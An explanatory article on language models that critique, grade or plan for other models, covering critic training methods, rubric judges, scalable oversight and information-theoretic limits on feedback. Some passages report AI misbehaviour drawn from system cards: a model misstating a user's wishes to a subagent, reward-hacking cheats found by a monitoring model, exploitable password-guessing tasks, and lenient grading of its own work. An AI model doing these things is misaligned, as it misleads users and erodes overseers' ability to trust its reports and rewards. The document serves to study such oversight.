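# Language models that critique or supervise other language models, and the information lost between them

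## What does it mean for one language model to supervise another in words?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers now often use one model to supervise another. One does a piece of work, and the other points out faults in the work, grades it, or writes the instructions for it beforehand. The models communicate through text, or through a number that software computes from text. The supervised model doesn't receive anything the supervisor worked out but didn't write down, and it may ignore or misread what it does receive.

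### What a model takes in, and how training changes it

A model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The context is all the text the model is given at each step, including the question, any documents, and its own output so far. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes models whose context holds a million tokens, the length of several novels. A model's only other source of information is its parameters, the numbers set during training. Two copies of a model have the same parameters but can answer the same question differently if their contexts differ, so one copy can usefully check another.

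The simplest kind of training is imitation, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to an example text. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) begins training a fault-finding model this way, on triples of a question, an answer and a written comment on the answer.

Reinforcement learning needs no example text. The model writes its own answers, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a reward, a number for how good it was. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes a common method, which is to sample several answers to one problem, subtract their average reward from each answer's reward, and make the above-average answers more probable. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25,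 so training makes each right answer more probable with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less probable with a weight of 0.25. These numbers don't show which line of a wrong answer contains the mistake.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher model, and how much it can learn depends on what it can see of the teacher. DeepSeek merges more than ten specialist models into one by letting the student write and comparing its probabilities, token by token, with those of the teachers. Training reduces a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Estimating this difference from only the token the student chose needs less computation, but DeepSeek rejected that method as unstable and compares the full distributions, over a vocabulary of more than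 100,000 tokens. Outsiders rarely have access to a teacher's full distributions. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) distils from two large models using only the text of their solutions, without their parameters, probabilities or hidden reasoning. Supervision in words is also limited to the text a model writes, though a paragraph still contains far more information than a single reward.

### Three arrangements

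In critique and revision, the actor is the model that does the work and the critic is the model that comments on it:

```
task x             →  actor   →  first answer y₀
x, y₀              →  critic  →  critique c
x, y₀, c           →  actor   →  revised answer y₁
```

Xi and colleagues divide the critic's job into deciding whether y₀ is right, which they call discriminability, and writing feedback that helps the actor improve, which they call helpfulness. A critic can do one without the other. If it writes excellent suggestions but cannot recognise a correct answer, it will lead the actor to abandon some correct answers. Critic models were already in use in 2022, when OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries so that human graders would notice more flaws. A single model can also write y₀, criticise it and revise it, either in one running context or in a fresh one that contains only the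 task and the answer.

The second arrangement puts a judge in the training loop:

```
task x             →  actor     →  answer y
x, y, rubric       →  judge     →  reward r
r                  →  training  →  changed actor
```

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a model often writes that too. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for prompting a model to break a user's request into criteria. A judge then reads the request, the answer and one criterion at a time, and replies yes, part or no. Software multiplies each result by the criterion's weight and adds them up. If yes counts as 1, part as one half and no as 0, an answer that gets yes, part and no on criteria weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.65. Training then uses this score to update the actor's parameters, without giving the actor the rubric or the three verdicts.

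Such chains can involve several models. In *MatrixReward* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five criteria for each of 2,560 requests, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family judges answers against them. A third, much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns from the resulting reward. The same Qwen judge also grades the benchmarks that measure the result, so a fault it misses could survive both training and testing. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early, related design that used a list of written principles as the standard.

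DeepSeek built the single-model counterpart, in which the actor also serves as the judge and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. DeepSeek says this produces "highly robust scoring" and reduces the need for human annotation, but its description of the method gives no figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives some reason for caution about models grading their own work. It reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

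In the third arrangement the supervisor writes before the work begins:

```
task x             →  planner       →  instructions i₁ … iₙ
each iₖ            →  worker k      →  result oₖ
x, o₁ … oₙ         →  planner       →  final answer y
```

Kimi K2.5 has a planner of this kind, which Moonshot calls an orchestrator. Reinforcement learning updates the planner while the workers' parameters stay frozen. Moonshot's reason is that a right or wrong final answer does not show which workers did well. The planner's reward is r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish. The first term scores the final result, the second rewards the planner for starting workers, and the third rewards workers finishing their subtasks, because otherwise the planner could earn the second term by starting workers without giving them sensible subtasks. Training gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only the final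 result is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses this reward as its standard worked example, but cautions that Moonshot has published too little about data and optimisation for anyone else to reproduce it.

The single-model counterpart is one model that does the whole task in one context. Moonshot needed r_parallel because planners tend to revert to working this way during training, which it calls serial collapse.

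### One wrong step in eight

Suppose a school orders 12 boxes of 20 notebooks at £1.50 a notebook. It gets a 10% discount, pays 20% tax on the discounted price and £12 for delivery, and splits the bill equally among 8 classes. An actor works out what each class pays:

1. 12 × 20 = 240 notebooks.
2. 240 × £1.50 = £360.
3. The discount is 10% of £360, or £36.
4. £360 − £36 = £324.
5. The tax is 20% of £360, or £72.
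6. £324 + £72 = £396.
7. £396 + £12 = £408.
8. £408 ÷ 8 = £51.

Step 5 calculates the tax on the wrong amount. The arithmetic in the later steps is correct, but it uses the wrong figure from step 5. The right answer is £50.10.

A critic reviewing an eight-step solution might write "wrong", "the error is in the second half", or "step 5 is wrong, because the tax applies to the discounted price of £324". If the actor trusts the critic and knows that exactly one step is wrong, the first message leaves eight candidate steps, the second leaves four, and the third leaves one and also gives the correction. Information theory can express this narrowing in bits. A reward of 0 for the whole solution carries the same information as "wrong".

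Information can go missing at three places on the way from the solution to its correction.

The first place information can be lost is between the work and the critic's judgement. The critic may check that 20% of £360 is £72 and pass the step without rereading the question to see which price the tax applies to. If the critic misses a fault this way, the critique can't report it, however it is worded.

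Information can also be lost between a critic's judgement and the text it writes. A critic may identify step 5 as the error in its own reasoning and still write "please check your calculations". The text can also contradict the information its writer had. Anthropic's monitoring caught a case in which a user had typed only "post", but Fable 5.1 told a subagent, the worker in a planner arrangement, that the user had personally written a review and six comments and wanted them published. A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic reports this general kind of behaviour in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It adds that the model may distort users' intentions to subagents slightly more often than its predecessor did, though changes in Anthropic's safeguards and subagent instructions could also explain the difference.

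The last place information can be lost is between the text and what the receiver does with it. Even with an exact description of the error in step 5, the actor may change £72 to £64.80 but leave £408 unchanged in step 7. It may also defend the original solution.

These losses are hard to tell apart when only the final answers are visible. In a hypothetical set of 100 solutions with such a fault, the critic notices 80 of the faults and names the faulty step for 60 of them, and the actor repairs 30 of those 60. If vague critiques never help, 70 answers remain wrong. Those answers don't show whether the system needs a critic that notices more faults, a critic that names them more explicitly, or an actor that repairs more of the faults it is told about.

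### Supervisors weaker than the models they supervise

In the notebook and sales tax examples, a person can check the critic. It is harder to supervise work that no available supervisor can fully check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the term to two definitions: making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work will be too much for human reviewers well before its difficulty is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have no real choice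 but to have a second model read what the first produced.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that written criticism may be the most one can ask of a supervisor that is weaker than the model it supervises. A weak model must more or less know the answer to label answers as right or wrong, but to criticize them it only needs to suggest a direction that does not mislead, such as a missing condition or an unchecked boundary case. The stronger actor can do the rest from its own knowledge. How much a message must contain therefore depends on the model reading it, and in the notebook problem a capable actor might need only the word "wrong" to find step 5.

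Their first experiments moderately support this. On 60 competition mathematics problems, an actor that solved 71.7% alone reached 75.0%, or two more problems, after critiques from a much smaller model that could solve only 40.0% itself. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a different pair of models went from 61.6% to 72.1%. Jin and colleagues also gave the actor deliberately bad critiques, where possible ones that had previously turned a right answer wrong. When one success in 16 attempts was enough, the actor scored 77.8% with no critique, 88.0% with the bad ones and 90.8% with the ordinary ones. So much of the improvement on IFEval may come from having a second try, but the tests include no run in which the actor revises without a critique. The content of the critiques clearly mattered on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where ordinary critiques raised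 the actor's score from 83.8% to 90.4% and bad ones left it at 83.3%.

### What laboratories do now

Laboratories' documents from 2026 describe models grading other models, or themselves, as an ordinary part of training. DeepSeek uses fixed rules and test cases where a program can check an answer. For everything else, it has replaced scalar reward models, which are trained on human ratings to output a single number, with a judge that works from rubrics. Moonshot divides the work similarly, applying model judges to chat, coding and search. It uses several alternative rubrics so that the actor cannot exploit the quirks of one. In both accounts the actor receives the judgement as a reward, whereas in the experiments of Xi and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues it reads a critique and revises.

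Anthropic discloses less about its rewards. Its September 2026 system card lists synthetic data from other models and preference judgements by human workers among its materials, and notes that the grader in a training task may or may not be a language model. Anthropic is more specific about models that monitor training. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, checked episodes from the training of Mythos 5.1 for cheating. In one large family of coding tasks, it found that about 0.06% of episodes earned a reward by cheating. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also describes having Claude Opus 4.5 score the company's training tasks from 0 to 100 on how much they might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of them.

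The same system card describes exploits that weaker checkers missed. Some tasks in which the model operates a computer rewarded it for guessing passwords. Anthropic audited all the computer-use tasks and found that around half encouraged or allowed such exploits. It had tested the tasks before use, but partly with older, less capable models that could not find the exploits the new model found. Weaker models have since found more exploits when given much more computation and better prompts and tools.

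None of this solves scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory uses a protocol designed for that problem, such as debate between models, in production.

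## How is a model trained to criticise another's work?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so developers training a critic must decide what makes one critique better than another. A program can check an arithmetic answer against the correct one, but a critique has no single correct version to check against. Two critics may describe the same fault in different words, or one may list several small faults while the other reports a single serious one. Even an accurate critique is little use to a reader who can't act on it. Developers have tried rewarding critiques that people prefer, and critiques after which the actor (the model being criticised) gets the answer right. In 2026 some began rewarding critiques only if a particular actor could follow them and improved as a result.

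### Critiques that people prefer

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. The models are long out of date, but the method is still a clear example of how to build a critic. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. OpenAI trained it much as it had trained ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's comparisons supplies the reward.

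People are poor at comparing critiques of ordinary code. They often disagreed about which of two was better, partly because an obscure complaint is hard to verify and partly because they might overlook a fault that both critiques had missed. Many answers also contained no serious fault. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to put faults in:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and writes an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in code review. One contractor changed a function that made several separate lists so that it made several references to the same list, and editing one then changed them all.
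2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own explanation. On scales from 1 to 7, they rate whether each critique reports the inserted bug, misses a severe problem, or contains a nitpick or an invented problem. They also rate how concise it is and how good it is overall.
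4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trains the critic against that reward model.

Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks. Critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did far worse, though only GPT-4 graded that comparison, in place of the human raters.

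Training also made the critic cautious. Its comments were more often right, but it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and on naturally occurring bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI offset this with a search that runs each time someone uses the critic. Software forces the model to begin quoting a passage of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation onto each. The first round produces four critiques and the next three produce eight each, 28 in total. The software then picks the critique with the highest value of

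```
reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages
```

A larger modifier selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The standard setting gave about four quoted passages per critique. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between the two would be best for training ChatGPT.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, and more than ChatGPT did when prompted to act as a critic. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even among the tenth of cases that most misled a classifier trained to detect tampering, the critic models caught about 54% of the bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of inserted bugs to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

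Inserted bugs resemble the critic's training data, so naturally occurring bugs are a harder test. For these, OpenAI used bugs in ChatGPT's code that an earlier reviewer had caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons, with a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. A conventional 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide but would still lie above 50%.

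Contractors also edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks, although contractors working alone produced the fewest. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading invented problems.

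The critic also found faults outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly to non-programming tasks, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of answers previously rated flawless. The 24% figure covers only answers the critic flagged, so the difference reflects which answers it flagged as well as how much its critiques helped reviewers.

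Preferred critiques don't always lead to better decisions. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. OpenAI had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution, and suspects this imbalance in computation explains the result.

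OpenAI later concluded that CriticGPT itself wasn't suitable for practical use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor that can read a whole code repository and run programs. OpenAI trained it to make fewer false alarms, even if it missed somewhat more bugs, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. The value of a comment is

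```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a missed bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with probability p of being right then saves 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes on average, so it is worth making if p is above about 21%. If the bug would take only 3 minutes to deal with later, the comment is never worth making. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, want a checker used in training to favour catching faults over avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm there wastes no developer's time, while a missed fault may teach the actor a bad habit. They also report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments.

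### Critiques after which the answer is right

If a program can check the actor's answers, it can also reward a critic without asking people which critique they prefer. Xi and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. They kept the actor's parameters frozen and trained only the critic. Let r(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with y₀ the actor's first answer and y₁ its revision. They began with three rewards that depend only on these two answers:

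```
r_refine      =  r(y₁)
r_Δ           =  r(y₁) − r(y₀)
r_correction  =  1    if y₀ is wrong and y₁ is right
                 0.2  if both are right
                 0    if y₁ is wrong
```

All three rewards produced unsatisfactory critics. Under r_refine and r_Δ, the critic became too conservative and encouraged the actor to keep its answers, which protected the right ones but left too many wrong ones in place. Under r_correction, the critic became too aggressive, helping the actor repair more wrong answers but also leading it to abandon right ones. This reward encourages such behaviour because it gives 1 for repairing a wrong answer and deducts only 0.2 for spoiling a right one.

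The critics also became better at recognising right answers and worse at recognising wrong ones, or the reverse. None of the three rewards depends on the critic's verdict. A critic that calls a wrong answer right still gets the full r_refine if the actor corrects the answer anyway, and a critic that correctly reports an error gets nothing if the actor fails to fix it. Helpfulness can therefore improve while discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, does not.

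Critique-RL, the method Xi and colleagues propose, trains discrimination first. The critic starts by imitating critiques from a small model of the same family, filtered to keep those that led to right revisions, so it needs no stronger teacher. It then goes through two stages of reinforcement learning:

```
stage 1:  r_dis  =  1 if the critic's verdict on y₀ is correct, otherwise 0
stage 2:  r_refine + 0.2·r_dis − β₂·KL(stage-1 critic ‖ current critic)
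```

The second stage still rewards correct verdicts, but also rewards correct revisions. A KL term penalises the critic for drifting from what it learned in stage 1, and a similar term in stage 1 keeps it close to its starting point. Calculating the rewards requires an answer key during training, but the finished critic works without one.

The table gives results for actors and critics built from Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, then the same figure for the critic's verdicts. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K school problems, and AQuA multiple-choice algebra questions. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision.

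| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 45.7 / – | 75.7 / – | 63.4 / – |
| Imitation only | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

Critique-RL raises accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over having no critic. On two other sets of problems, which the critic had not trained on, the average gain is 5.7 points. These gains include any benefit of having a second try, because the baseline is the actor's first answer. The comparison with CTRL removes that advantage, since both methods let the actor revise its answer after a critique. Critique-RL beats CTRL by 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K, but by only 0.8 on AQuA, even though its verdicts there are 6.4 points more accurate.

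In experiments with a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, the critic judged 68.2% of AQuA answers correctly after stage 1. That figure fell to 61.6% when stage 2 rewarded only the revision, without r_dis or the KL term, and rose to 69.9% when stage 2 included both. Skipping stage 1 lowered final accuracy by only 1 point on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA. Continuing to reward correct verdicts in stage 2 therefore seems at least as important as teaching the critic to make them in stage 1.

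In a separate test, an answer checker identified the wrong answers for the system, so the critic only had to give useful advice. The critic trained with Critique-RL still did better than the others, which suggests that learning to judge answers had also improved its advice.

Two papers from 2026 combine the two rewards in other ways. *ReCrit*, which trains critical reasoning on scientific questions, gives +1 for correcting a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right answer, −1 for making a right answer wrong and −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong. The difference in reward between keeping and losing a right answer (1.6) is therefore larger than the difference between correcting and leaving a wrong one (1.1), which removes the incentive for aggressive criticism that r_correction creates. *ProCrit*, which detects sarcasm in images with text, trains its critic on both skills at once by adding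 a reward for accurate scores to a reward for improved revisions.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses the same two stages to train a critic of generated web pages, first for accuracy and then for helpfulness. Browser tests determine which of the user's requirements a page meets. The critic's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones count equally, so it can't score well by saying that every requirement is met. Helpfulness comes later because it depends on the model that revises the page as well as on the critique.

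*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that rewarding only the verdict also rewards critiques that reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. It samples several revisions from each critique and adds their success to the verdict reward, assuming that sound reasoning will lead to right answers more often. This made the trained model better at both solving problems and criticising solutions.

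### Critiques that a particular actor can use

A good revision doesn't prove that the critique helped, because a capable actor (the model revising its work) may ignore the critique and find the fault itself. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in creative writing and research reports, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

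The first experiment varied the critic and the actor separately, using Qwen3 models and scoring on a ten-point scale. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one raised a judge model's rating of the critiques by 0.13 points, but an 8-billion-parameter actor's adherence to them fell by 0.22. The gain from revision rose by only 0.09. Keeping the critique fixed and using a 32-billion-parameter actor instead raised adherence by 1.00 and the gain by 0.31. A larger actor would probably revise better even without a critique, so the adherence scores are more direct evidence that the same critique is more useful to some actors than to others.

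One example shows how a better critique can be less useful. A smaller and a larger critic both reviewed a martial-arts story built around calligraphy. The smaller critic asked for separate additions, such as a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the actor made most of them. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, and the actor adopted only fragments. The judge rated the larger critic's advice higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but rated the resulting revision much lower for adherence to the advice (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the effect, and warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better.

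The reward, TAISCORE, is an overall score from 1 to 10 given by a judge model that reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. Before giving it, the judge scores four things: whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether the aspect the critique addressed improved, and whether both texts stayed faithful to the task. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the same actor revises the answer once with each. Training compares each critique's overall score with the average of the four, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.5, and also divides the difference by the scores' standard deviation.

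All four critiques address the same answer and go to the same actor, so differences in score come from the critiques and from randomness in the revisions.

On WritingBench, a test of writing quality, the actor's first answers scored 72.33 out of 100. The next table shows how much its revisions raised that score before the actor itself was trained.

| Feedback given to the actor | Gain in points |
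|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve | 0.97 |
| The same general critique for every answer | 1.01 |
| A TAISCORE critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on the critique's quality alone | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on the revision's quality alone | 2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAISCORE | 2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain would have come from a second try alone. The rest depends on the critique's content, since a critique in the same style but about a different answer led to worse results than no critique. The best critic's advantage over the critic trained on revision quality is harder to interpret, because that critic's reward had only three levels (worse, equal or better), while TAISCORE has ten. The finer scale alone could have made training more effective.

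TAISCORE also makes the critic dependent on the judge's judgement. To test this, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions with the same instructions. The two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked without a tie, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A critic helps an actor more when it is trained for that actor. The same study trained three critics, each for a different actor, and used each critic to produce revisions for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 actor. The actor gained 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with one trained for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.29 with one trained for a small Llama model from Meta. Most of what a critic learns from one actor therefore seems to carry over to another.

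As the actor improves, the advice it needs may change, so a critic trained for its earlier version may fall behind. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, update the critic and the actor together on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or doing experiments in a simulated laboratory. Their critic earns

```
r_c = ln[(1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)]
```

where s₀ and s₁ are the scores of the first attempt and the revision, from 0 to 1. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, because the last errors are usually the hardest to find. With a plain difference in scores as the reward, the final result fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on the shopping task and from 82.9 to 78.6 in the laboratory.

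The critiques became more specific as the actor improved. On the shopping task, the share of critiques that a separate model classed as coarse fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share it classed as fine-grained rose from 13% to 42%. When Li and colleagues froze the critic, the 4-billion-parameter actor's laboratory score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 it reached when trained without a critic. However, the frozen critic seems to have been the untrained starting model, so the drop may reflect missing training as much as outdated advice. Their critic is also given the official score before it writes, so it doesn't have to work out for itself whether the actor did well.

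Kim and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they gave both versions the same total amount of training data. Alternating between training the critic and training the actor over three rounds raised the trained actor's WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72. The difference is small, but human raters preferred the alternating version on 36 of 49 writing tasks and the non-alternating version on 5. Alternation also updates the actor's own revisions that it learns from, which may account for part of the benefit.

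### Scoring three critiques of the notebook bill

The standards can disagree even about a short calculation. In the notebook problem, step 5 charges tax on £360 when it should use the discounted £324, and each class should pay £50.10. Suppose a weak actor receives one of these critiques:

- **A:** "The answer is wrong. Step 5 taxes the price before the discount. Replace the eight steps with one general formula for any discount, tax rate and delivery charge, then substitute the numbers." The actor tries, but its formula taxes the delivery charge as well, and it answers £50.40.
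- **B:** "The answer is wrong. Step 5 should tax £324." The actor corrects step 5 and the steps after it, and answers £50.10.
- **C:** "The answer is wrong. The multiplication in step 2 is incorrect." The actor finds nothing wrong with step 2, rechecks the rest, notices the tax error itself and answers £50.10.

The scores below are invented, apart from those in the Critique-RL column, which follow from its stage 2 reward without the KL term.

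| Critique | Human rating (1–7) | Critique-RL reward | TAISCORE (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 2 |

A human rater might rank A first, because it explains the error and suggests a more general method. Critique-RL ranks A last and scores B and C equally, because both give the right verdict and are followed by a right answer. TAISCORE ranks B first and C last, because C identifies a correct step as an error and the actor reached the right answer without its help.

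Sampling more revisions would separate B from C under Critique-RL's reward too. If the actor succeeds nine times in ten with B and three times in ten with C, B's average reward is 1.1 and C's is 0.5. Changing the actor would change the ranking again. A stronger actor could derive A's formula correctly, which would raise A's reward to 1.2 and probably bring its TAISCORE close to B's. A's human rating would still be 7, because the rater never sees the revision.

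## How can the information lost between two models be measured?

The rewards described so far depend on what happens after the actor reads a critique, so they reflect both the critique's content and the actor's skill. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, can measure the information in the critique alone, but it needs a definite question that the critique is supposed to answer. For the notebook bill, the question is which of the eight steps contains the mistake.

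### Bits in a critique

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly one of the eight steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, three such questions are enough to find it, because each can halve the number of candidates. Naming the wrong step therefore conveys 3 bits.

Entropy extends this to cases where the possibilities aren't equally likely. If W is the wrong step and p(w) is the probability that it is step w, then

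```
H(W) = − Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w)
```

If a mistake is equally likely to be in any of eight steps, the entropy is −8 × ⅛ × log₂ ⅛ = 3 bits. If half of all mistakes were in step 5 and the rest spread evenly over the other seven steps, the entropy would be 2.40 bits, because a reader who knew this could guess step 5 and be right half the time.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a message M reduces this uncertainty:

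```
I(W; M) = H(W) − H(W | M)
```

H(W | M) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the message. Take a critic that names the wrong step correctly 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. After reading "step 5", the reader should give step 5 a probability of 0.8 and each other step 0.2/7, or about 0.029:

```
H(W | M) = −0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 7 · (0.2/7) · log₂ (0.2/7)
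         = 0.2575 + 1.0259
         = 1.2834 bits
I(W; M)  = 3 − 1.2834 ≈ 1.72 bits
```

A critic that is right 80% of the time thus conveys only 57% of the information. How much it conveys also depends on what it does in the other 20% of cases:

| Critic's behaviour | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|
| Always names the wrong step | 3.00 |
| Always names the step after the wrong one | 3.00 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise admits it can't tell | 2.40 |
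| Right 80% of the time, otherwise names the next step | 2.28 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise names another step at random | 1.72 |
| Only reports which half the mistake is in | 1.00 |
| Only writes "wrong" | 0.00 |

A critic that answers "don't know" instead of guessing conveys 0.68 bits more, because the reader can tell which critiques to trust. The critic that always names the next step (step 1 after step 8) is never right, yet it conveys the full 3 bits because a reader who knew the pattern could count back one step. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could recover, but a real actor that took this critic's answers literally would look in the wrong place every time.

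The verdict "wrong" gives no information here only because the reader already knows that one step is wrong. If half of all solutions were correct, an accurate verdict would provide 1 bit, and if nine in ten were correct, it would provide 0.47 bits on average. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 never carries more than 1 bit per solution. None of these figures includes information about how to correct the error, which is a separate question.

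### Why a message can't contain more than its source

Let Y be the right answer, C everything the first model can see, and M a message it writes from C. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

```
I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)
```

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves the corresponding result for error rates. Suppose a second model reads only M and gets 10% of its answers wrong. A model that has C can write M exactly as the first model would, with the same random choices, and then answer as the second model would. It will also get 10% wrong, and it may do better by using C in some other way. The lowest error rate achievable from C therefore can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M.

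The loss has an exact size, because mutual information obeys a rule of addition:

```
I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)
```

The last term is the information about the answer that C would add for someone who had already read M. It can't be negative, which proves the inequality again. In the notebook example, the problem and the solution together determine which step is wrong, so they contain all 3 bits. The critic that guesses at random when it fails loses 1.28 of those bits.

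Tran and Kiela conclude that a single model with the full context, C, is guaranteed to do at least as well as several models passing messages. The proof supports this only for the best possible reader of C. That reader may have to write the message, M, before it can answer, and the proof doesn't count the tokens this takes. Real models also overlook things in long contexts. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃, in which some text is missing, altered or buried among distractions. Under the theorem, M still can't be more informative than C, but it may be more informative than C̃. A well-made message can therefore help a model that would have overlooked something in the original context, a prediction they also tested in experiments comparing one agent with several.

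The theorem also requires M to depend only on C. If the critic runs the actor's code, looks up a reference or has learned something in training that the actor hasn't, it is using another source, K, and its message can contain as much information as C and K together.

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measured how much documents help a model answer questions. They gave a model 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, and calculated −log₂ P(right answer | question, documents). This is the number of bits an efficient code would need to convey the answer to someone who already had the model, the question and the documents. Without useful documents, the average was 24.46 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 23 million. Relevant documents reduced the average by 18.29 bits to 6.17, or about one in 72.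 A mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents reduced it by 17.13 bits, and irrelevant documents on similar topics reduced it by only 2.95.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to criticism, a system proposed protein sequences that had to pass a set of automatic checks. One version received no explanation when a sequence failed, while in the other a checker reported which required pattern was missing and the system could attempt up to two repairs. Both versions began with the same proposals. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average description length from 402.99 to 27.58 bits. Most of that reduction comes from the coding scheme, which writes out the original sequence in full whenever the system fails, so the success rates are easier to interpret than the bits.

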